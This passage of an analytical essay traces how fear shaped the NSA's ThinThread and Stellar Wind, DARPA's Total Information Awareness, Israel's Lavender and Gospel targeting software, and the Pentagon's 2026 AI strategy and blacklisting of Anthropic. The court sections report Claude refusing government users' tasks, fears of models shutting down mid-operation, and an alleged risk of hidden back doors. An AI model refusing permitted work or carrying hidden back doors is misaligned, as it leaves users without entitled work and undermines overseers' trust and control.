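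The people who complained suffered for it. In 2007, FBI agents looking for the source of leaks to the press raided their homes, and in 2010 prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act. They dropped the felony charges the next year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. This history matters to any organization that depends on staff to report bad decisions, including AI labs.

### What the attacks changed

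In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect communications and records inside the United States without the court orders that the law normally required. The program became known as Stellar Wind. The Intercept reports that the NSA used some of ThinThread's analytic components in the program without their privacy protections. According to Eddington, the original developers had left the agency by the end of October, after learning what it was doing with their work.

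Before the attacks, the NSA's lawyers had worried that ThinThread would take in too much American data even with identities masked. Within weeks of the attacks, the agency was using parts of it on Americans' data without masking. The timing, the departure from earlier practice and the stated purpose of preventing another attack all point to fear as the cause. Al-Qaeda was a real threat and had just killed nearly 3,000 people, but that does not explain why the NSA needed to remove the masking. ThinThread's designers had meant the software to find suspicious contacts first and leave identifying any Americans among them until later, with legal action where necessary.

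They also believed that ThinThread could have prevented the attacks. Drake said that when the NSA ran it on existing databases afterward, it found evidence of the plot that other systems had missed, and that managers suppressed the result. But a plot is much easier to find in old data once its members' names are known, and the public has never seen the test.

### Total Information Awareness

The attacks also led DARPA, which had run Strategic Computing, to set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, headed it. The office's main program, Total Information Awareness, aimed to find terrorists from the traces their preparations leave in records. People planning an attack have to travel, rent rooms, buy materials and talk to one another, and Poindexter thought software could detect that combination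 among everyone else's ordinary transactions.

Poindexter had worked in the 1990s on Genoa, a DARPA project to help officials analyze a developing crisis. Its successor, Genoa II, became part of the new program and was meant to let analysts at different agencies test competing explanations together. Another component, Genisys, would let analysts search many separate databases as if they were one. A third would extract names, places and events from text and look for links among them.

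DARPA also paid for privacy research. One proposed device, a "privacy appliance", would stand between the analyst and the data. It would hide identities at first, reveal more only when the analyst had the authority to see it, and log every search in a record the analyst could not alter. ThinThread's masks were based on a similar idea.

Critics doubted that the main idea could work, because terrorists are so rare. In a country of 300 million people with 1,000 plotters, software that caught every plotter and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still flag about 300,000 innocent people, or 300 for every plotter. Poindexter's office answered that it would search for particular patterns, worked out by teams imagining how an attack might be prepared, rather than for anything unusual. That could reduce false alarms, but only if real plotters behaved as the teams imagined.

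Congress restricted the program early in 2003, and DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness that May. In July senators publicized a related plan for a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations, and Poindexter resigned soon afterward. In September Congress ended the program's funding and closed most of the office's work. The Department of Defense Inspector General's audit, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), is dated that December, too late to have influenced the decision.

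However, the law made an exception that let the intelligence agencies fund "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism, with the details in a classified annex. The tools could be used only for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence work overseas or against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two main parts of Poindexter's program had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters under new names. The prototype network had become Basketball, and Genoa II had become Topsail. According to Harris, the privacy research did not move with them.

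The budget was secret, so outsiders could not establish how much work continued, but the wording of the law fits Harris's report. Congress had acted out of fear of government surveillance, but its action also ended research meant to restrain that surveillance. Nobody may have intended this. Agencies that expected to use the tools only on foreigners had less reason to pay for protecting Americans' privacy, and that work had no other obvious sponsor.

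In both ThinThread and Total Information Awareness, the protections were separate from the analysis, so an agency could remove the protections and keep the analysis. If the search functions had been built not to run without the masks and audit records, the protections would have been harder to remove, though a determined agency could still have rebuilt the system.

### Why agencies under shock extend old routines

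In *Spying Blind* (2007), a book about the CIA and the FBI, the political scientist Amy Zegart studied why American intelligence agencies are so slow to change. She examined twelve reports on intelligence and counterterrorism that commissions, government bodies and think tanks issued between 1991 and 2001. The reports contained 340 recommendations about intelligence. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268. Zegart also interviewed officials and traced 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the 11 September plot.

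She gives three reasons for the failure to adapt. First, agencies resist change because their habits, career incentives and internal cultures favor the work they already do. At the FBI, for example, agents advanced by solving crimes after the fact, so analysts who looked for future attacks had low standing, even after 2001. Second, presidents and members of Congress gain little from the long effort to reform agencies. Third, power in American government is so divided that opponents have many chances to block a reform.

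These obstacles remain when an agency is attacked. A scare can bring in money without changing how people work, as it did at the newspapers Clark Gilbert studied. This pattern resembles threat rigidity, though the agencies Zegart studied were rigid well before the shock. It would explain why the NSA responded to an intelligence failure by collecting more data and keeping its large contract.

Her evidence doesn't cover the NSA's choice of software or DARPA's research, so applying it to them is an inference. The study itself is also open to objection. By counting recommendations, she treats all of them as worth adopting and misses changes that no commission had proposed, such as the unit the CIA set up in 1996 to track Osama bin Laden. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorism center, has disputed the 9/11 Commission's similar account, arguing that the agencies recognized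 the danger and warned of it. Missed opportunities are far easier to identify once the outcome is known.

Zegart's explanation does not fit Trailblazer well, because Hayden wanted to break with past practice and the program seems to have suffered from too much ambition as well as old habits. Stellar Wind is even harder to explain. Since 1978 the law had generally required a court order before the NSA could target Americans' communications inside the country, and two decades of training had made that limit one of the agency's strongest routines. If fear did the most damage to the newest safeguards, this one should have held. But the NSA set it aside within weeks when the president, whom the agency was used to obeying, ordered it to.

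## Israel's target-finding software after 7 October 2023

Israel's military loosened its rules on bombing within hours of the attack of 7 October 2023, faster than the NSA had acted in 2001. Fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip, had killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and taken roughly 250 hostages. The military already had software for finding people and buildings to strike in Gaza, and after the attack it seems to have changed the software much less than the rules for using it.

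Most of the evidence comes from anonymous soldiers and officials, some of whom withheld their names because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The magazine's earlier article, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, relied on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The broadest reporting is a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets, and verified the military's orders with officers who knew them. More than a dozen people spoke to The Washington Post for a report that the NZ Herald republished.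 Some officers may have talked to several of these reporters, so the accounts may not be independent.

### What the military had before the attack

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, points analysts to buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. It combines sources such as intercepted calls, drone footage and satellite pictures. Its image recognition could search years of satellite photographs for small changes in farmland where Hamas might have buried a launcher. A former military leader told the Post that this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. If an analyst accepted a suggestion, a senior officer added it to the "target bank", a database of places and people the military might strike.

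According to +972 Magazine, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Engineers supplied data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The software learned which traits these members shared and looked for the same traits in everyone else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's score. Officers chose the score above which someone counted as a possible target, so the number of possible targets depended on both the officers and the software.

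The military set up a division to produce targets in 2019 and used the Gospel in an 11-day conflict with Hamas in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day. An officer told +972 that the military had developed Lavender for the current war, but the Post dates it to 2020. The earlier date is more likely, because the head of the data science center at Unit 8200, Israel's electronic eavesdropping unit, described a system of this kind in a 2023 lecture and said it had identified Hamas missile commanders in 2021.

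The better explanation for why Israel built these systems is a shortage of targets, not the 7 October attack. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets during the fighting in both 2014 and 2021. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book under a pen name about removing the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

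Some of the unit's officers had doubts well before the war. An internal audit found that some language software misunderstood Arabic slang, and reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. Two former commanders told the Post that the emphasis on AI was a significant reason the attack surprised Israel. An analyst had uncovered Hamas's plan for crossing the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. If the two former commanders are right, the military responded to the failure by relying more on the methods that had contributed to it, much as Staw and colleagues would predict.

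### The orders of the first weeks

At 1 p.m. on the day of the attack, military leaders authorized mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of people and sites that had never been a priority, including the lowest-ranking fighters. The table shows how the rules reportedly changed.

| Rule | Before the attack | Early in the war | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters whom officers could strike at home | Mainly senior commanders | Any member of Hamas's armed wing | Kingsley; +972 Magazine |
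| Civilians an officer could endanger per strike | Often none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Up to 20 | Kingsley |
| Human intelligence needed to support a Lavender prediction | Two pieces | One, and in some cases none | The Post |
| Warning shots on roofs | Standard for some targets | Optional, and rare in practice | Kingsley |
| Status of Lavender's list | An aid to analysts | Accepted in bulk after about two weeks | +972 Magazine |

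A senior officer told Kingsley that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. It also feared an invasion by Hamas's allies in Lebanon. The danger from Hamas was real, because its fighters were still inside Israel when the order went out. The invasion from Lebanon never came, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

Fear was probably not the only motive. Anger could explain the sudden change as well as fear does, and several of +972's sources spoke of revenge. One thought senior officials wanted a visible victory to repair their reputations. Five senior officers described the mood to Kingsley with the same Hebrew slang phrase, which means attacking without restraint.

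Commanders passed decisions down to their subordinates, whereas threat rigidity predicts that they would keep more for themselves. One officer told +972 that because the number of attacks had fallen, he decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when suspects entered their homes. Officers also made each decision with less information, which fits the theory better.

The air force used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, and intelligence officers came under intense pressure to refill it. Some units had very little time to locate tens of thousands of junior fighters. A unit could lower the Lavender score required for an attack without rewriting the software, and an officer whom +972 calls B. said his unit did this on days when it didn't have enough targets.

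The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. According to +972, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one of the officers it cites said the bombing took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Other sources said it ended later and credited American pressure. Kingsley gives firmer dates. From November 5, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat, and by late January they needed it for nearly all such deadly strikes. The limits were still looser than before the war.

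### How much checking officers did

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, according to four of +972's six sources. One source, B., called this a peak and said the number depended on how broadly his superiors defined a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, the list included police officers and civil defense workers. Neither the Times nor the Post gave its own total, and the military denies that a "kill list" existed.

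The best-known figure, 20 seconds of human review per target, comes from B.'s description of his own work. He said he checked only that the person was a man, usually by voice, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Another person told the Post that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from either system took between three minutes and five hours. At least eight officers told Kingsley that practice varied by unit. Some units confirmed that someone was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas, while in others, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. The 20-second figure is therefore better evidence of how little review some officers did than of the average review time.

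The reports largely agree on the limit for civilian deaths. Kingsley's figure of 20 comes from a military order. One officer also told +972 the limit was 20, another said 15, and B. recalled it dropping to five after a week and then rising again. Commanders approved strikes on a few senior Hamas leaders knowing that each strike would endanger more than 100 civilians.

Such a limit works only if officers know how many people are in the building, and often they did not. Early in the war they commonly relied on a simple model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with prewar levels. If a neighborhood seemed three-quarters empty, they assumed that every building in it was too. The model did not account for dead batteries, network failures or families crowding together for shelter. On November 16, 2023, a strike hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka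 family had lived before the war. By then it held 52 people, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. According to Kingsley, the model would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians there. The military said it had been aiming at a tunnel.

Starting in November, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli air force analysts also asked for more drone surveillance, but their requests had little effect for several weeks. The military rarely counted civilian deaths after a strike, so its officers had almost no way to find out how wrong the model was.

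### What a 10 percent error rate means

+972 reported that the army approved wider use of Lavender after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found 90 percent of them correct. At that error rate, a list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700 mistakes. This is not a count of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list, and a strike could also kill relatives and neighbors, whether or not the entry was correct.

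Estimating accuracy from a sample adds some uncertainty. If the sample held 300 names, the standard error would be the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 87 to 93 percent accuracy, or about 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes among 37,000 names.

A larger sample would narrow that range but would not make the result apply to names added later under a lower threshold. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so a larger share of them are likely to be mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of the first 20,000 names are correct, and that officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 more, of which 70 percent are correct. The list now has 7,100 mistakes (2,000 + 5,100), an error rate of 19 percent, but the officers using it still believe the rate is 10 percent.

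The data also went out of date, because Palestinians often changed phones during the war or passed them to relatives. B. said this caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

According to +972, the checkers counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defense workers. A clerk or firefighter who wasn't a fighter might therefore have been counted as a correct identification.

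Hamas's estimated size also provides a rough outside check on the 90 percent figure. +972 Magazine reported that Israel put Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. If a list of 37,000 were 90 percent correct, it would include 33,300 real militants. Islamic Jihad members could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had found the great majority of both groups. That seems unlikely, because B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

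### The military's reply and the legal argument

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the main allegations. Its fullest statement, which the IDF (2024) published that June and last updated on October 19, 2026, calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike targets unlawfully. Under its procedures:

- a trained analyst must identify every target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it
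- a separate operational commander decides whether to strike
- the expected military advantage and civilian harm must be assessed for each strike individually, never for a whole category

In this account, the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to review, and the analyst then independently examines the basis for each suggestion. Lavender is a general-purpose database that organizes existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. The IDF says that both tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors, and that it needs them because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides them among civilians.

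The IDF also told the Guardian in April 2024 that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It said its legal policy on who can be targeted had not changed during the war, and it denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said they remained lawful. It added that the war was hard to compare with others because of the scale of the attack and Hamas's use of tunnels and civilian areas. It also said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

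Much of what the IDF says is compatible with the officers' accounts, because it describes what its procedures require and they described what their units did under pressure. Its denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In the 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science center said his team ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants and chose a threshold. He also said people made the final decisions, which supports the military's broader point.

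Some of the officers also defended the software. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought it made sense to save analysts' time for senior commanders and accept errors with junior ones.

The legal dispute is mostly about what human review has to achieve. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. It has no rules specific to AI and sets no minimum time for a decision. The IDF argues that it meets these duties because an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each make a judgment. If B.'s account is accurate, the critics have the better argument on this point. An analyst who checks only for a male voice cannot tell whether the man is a fighter, so the later approvals would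 rely on the same unchecked prediction.

The fixed civilian limits are less clear-cut, because an officer could work under a limit of 20 civilian deaths and still weigh every strike, as the IDF says its officers must. One of +972's sources said nobody did in practice. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense institute, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully test the claims without access to the systems.

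### Inquiries and supplier limits in 2025 and 2026

No outside body is publicly known to have had that access. When Kingsley's report appeared in December 2024, a military panel was looking into hundreds of strikes, nobody faced charges, and the military was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. +972 Magazine later revealed an internal intelligence database that implied 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians, as it recounts in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. That figure covers deaths from every kind of attack, so it cannot be used to calculate Lavender's error rate.

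The clearest new restriction came from a supplier, Microsoft. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft (2025) said its terms of service prohibited such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

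Smith's message did not name the unit, but Fialkov (2026) identifies the unit in the allegations as Unit 8200 in *Over the IDF Surveillance Storm*, an article in the Israeli technology press. The outside inquiry ended in 2026. That June, Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Adelson's (2026) *After the Storm Around the IDF and 8200* on the news site ynet.

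Microsoft cut services over surveillance and did not say that it had cut off either targeting system. SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* notes an Associated Press report that the ministry also used Azure to run AI systems tied to airstrikes, so the decision may have affected more than stored phone calls. One supplier's refusal has limited effect in any case, a problem that also applies to Anthropic's limits on American military use. According to a Washington Post report quoted by Common Dreams, a Google employee warned in an internal document that Israel's military would turn to Amazon if Google did not quickly give it more access.

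## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the American military decided that its AI suppliers should no longer restrict how it used their products, the way Microsoft had restricted Israel's defense ministry. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department. In it he ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster and described this as a race. Seven weeks later President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to drop two of its limits on how they could be used.

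### A race with no named opponent

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that therefore "speed wins". He wrote that the United States was ahead of its adversaries, but he did not name any rival country.

The missile gap, by contrast, was a fear of being behind, and it came with numerical estimates that could later be checked. Hegseth gave no estimate of what any rival could do or when it might catch up. The memo's classified annex may contain one, although he mentioned the annex only as a source of special projects.

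He attributed the urgency to the progress of American AI companies, which he said was fueling the race. The department therefore has a reason to hurry whenever one of those companies releases a model, even if no foreign military has done anything new.

The memo is weak evidence of what Hegseth privately feared. DARPA's director had cited the threat from Japan to win money for Strategic Computing even though he doubted it, and Hegseth may likewise have exaggerated to get a huge bureaucracy moving. But his staff had to carry out the order whether or not he was afraid.

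### How the race became rules

Hegseth started with seven "Pace-Setting Projects".

| Project | Area | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Have elite units and technology companies try new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Combat | Use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Speed up simulations to stay ahead of adversaries that use AI |
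| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed methods of deterrence with changing pressure on adversaries |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million staff access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

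Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to senior officials every month. Intended users had to demonstrate a first version within six months. Every military department and command had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the same approach. The Chief Digital and AI Office would rank these by speed and impact.

Hegseth told that office to measure how quickly the seven projects deployed their systems, how much people used AI, and what effect it had on missions. The figures for use and effect would largely decide which systems got more money. He did not ask for a count of errors or accidents. Nextgov, a trade publication, reported in July that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, but that is little evidence that the tool improved anyone's work. Commanders have a reason to use AI where it doesn't help, because Hegseth ordered a budget review of any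 exercise that did not meaningfully include it.

Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. He had Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of obstacles included contracting and hiring, but also security approvals, certification, and test and evaluation (the formal checking of a system before and during use). He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

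Hegseth repeated the point on January 12 at SpaceX headquarters. Lopez's report of the speech for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers in areas such as testing "are now treated as operational risks". Officials usually use that term for a system that might fail in use, but Hegseth used it for the checks meant to find such failures.

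The memo also redefined "responsible AI". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models without "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, warned that such language could conflict with the safety limits that AI companies commonly put on their products.

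### Whether delay is riskier than "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth justified the hurry with a comparison. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define "alignment". In AI research it usually means how well a model's behavior matches what its developers or users intend, so the sentence would mean that the department should accept models that sometimes do the wrong thing. But officials also use the word for agreement among offices, and the sentence comes in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant only that managers shouldn't wait for everyone to agree. The AI meaning seems more likely in an AI strategy, though the text is ambiguous.

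To support the comparison, someone would have to estimate what a rival could gain during a given delay and how much harm testing during that delay would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff use an AI tool to draft 1,000 plans a month, and that a month of testing would cut the share with a serious hidden error from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Skipping the test would let the staff start a month earlier and draft 1,000 plans in that month. But 10 of those plans would be bad, and each later month would bring 8 more bad plans than it would have with testing, for a total of 98 extra over a year. That may be justified if the plans are for ordering office supplies, but for air strikes it would be justified only if an enemy could gain a great deal in that month.

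When errors are easy to see, users could find the fault in the first month, which would hold the total to about 10. That is an argument for speed, but the errors in Israel's estimates of civilians in Gaza were not easy to see.

The memo doesn't estimate either risk, and it gives no failure rates or examples of harm from delay. Hegseth also applied the same comparison of risks to everything from office software to strikes, although the answer must differ among them. He may be right about some of the seven projects, but he gave his staff no way to tell which ones.

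### The office that tests weapons

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered a sharp cut to the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which he presented as a way to remove redundant work. This weakened one of the department's main independent checks more than seven months before he signed the AI strategy memo, so the strategy cannot have caused the cut.

Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they were eager to buy. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system in conditions as close to combat as possible. The services run the tests. The office approves the test plans for major programs, observes the tests, and reports to the secretary and Congress on whether the system works. A major weapons program generally cannot enter full production until the office has reported.

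The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that duty, because a statute imposes it. But the duty applies to major programs, and a commercial language model that the department subscribes to may never become one. Department policy probably requires much of the checking of such a model, and the board can waive that policy. The testing office also has a smaller staff, so it is less able to closely examine the AI in weapons it still has to review.

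### The case for speed

The strategy's defenders reasonably complain that the Pentagon buys software too slowly. The department begins planning a budget roughly two years before it can spend the money, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He also complained in his speech that much of the military's data was held in separate systems where engineers could not use it.

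Rivals are also working on military AI, though the memo does not discuss them. China's government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In Ukraine, both armies have had to revise drone software repeatedly as the other side adapted. A slow military can lose people while it waits for a software fix, as the radar story in DARPA's 1983 plan suggests.

Defenders can add that Hegseth still wants testing, but of a different kind. He called for constant field trials, with feedback "within days not years". According to Holland & Knight, a companion memo of the same date sets aside money for rapid upgrades from the 2028 budget onward and links that money to continuous testing.

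These arguments support faster budgeting, contracting and updating much better than they support waiving tests. If the department cut a year from its contracting, it could add a month of testing and still finish eleven months sooner. The memo lists testing delays alongside the other delays as obstacles, and it has the official responsible for accelerating AI decide which ones to remove.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

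Anthropic's dispute with the department began before the memo. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon gave it clearance for top secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the agencies were using Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the commercial product. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could select and attack a target on its own.

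In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

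The disagreement was partly about how much protection the word "lawful" gives. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a department policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without asking Congress. A contract that allowed every lawful use would have let Anthropic's limits loosen whenever the policy did. The department answered that elected leaders and their appointees should make such choices, not a company. That is a strong argument about who should decide on a military operation, but a weaker reason for buying a product for a use that its maker considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

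Hegseth's January memo turned a demand in one negotiation into a rule for every supplier, which left Michael less room to compromise. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

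Amodei publicly refused on February 26, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump announced that all federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

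### Why one designation fell and the other stood

Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3 under two laws that allow the department to keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. Congress wrote the first, section 3252 of the defense code, after worrying in 2010 about attacks through imported technology. It passed the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

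Lin struck down the section 3252 designation on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | 2018 act (Washington) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
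| Did Anthropic's limits qualify? | No, because it stated them openly | Yes, whatever its motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |

The difference in wording between the two laws explains part of the split. Lin concluded that section 3252 is about covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract. The 2018 act does not require the source to be an adversary, and Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, read "manipulate" as simply meaning to control something skillfully. On his reading, the law covers "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The opinion is quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*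 (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department found unreasonable. That is a serious problem because software licenses routinely restrict what a customer may do.

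The judges also saw the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit said that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

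The San Francisco ruling makes these incidents look less serious. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the staff whose prompts Claude refused were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with another contractor, but the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. Anthropic's ban on the two uses was only a contract term, and the company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter, shut down or observe a model once the department had installed it.

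### Whether the Pentagon feared Anthropic

Michael made the official case for the danger in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. The government later backed away from the back-door claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect.

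Michael wrote his assessment three days after Hegseth announced the result. The department's regulations assigned the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating with Anthropic. The Air Force's missile estimates had competing estimates, but the files the government gave the San Francisco court included no assessment competing with Michael's.

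Other government actions fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and called the security argument an "empty invocation of national security".

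The majority of the Washington appeals court held that the department had enough support to see a risk under a broad law, and that judges should defer to it on national security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The majority did not find that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything, so the ruling supports Hegseth's legal authority more than the accuracy of his fear.

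Lin has the better evidence on the motive. The government told her court that Anthropic might have secretly altered its models even if it had signed the contract, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal to sign was the whole problem. But the department could reasonably have had a narrower worry than sabotage. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a commander would want to know about a refusal before a battle. The department could check for refusals when it and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. The 30-day target for installing new models would leave less time for those tests.

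At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The models that might replace Claude are black boxes too. If Hegseth meant "alignment" in the technical sense, he told his department in January to accept unpredictable behavior for the sake of speed, and by March he was treating the risk of such behavior as a reason to exclude one supplier.

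### What other suppliers agreed to

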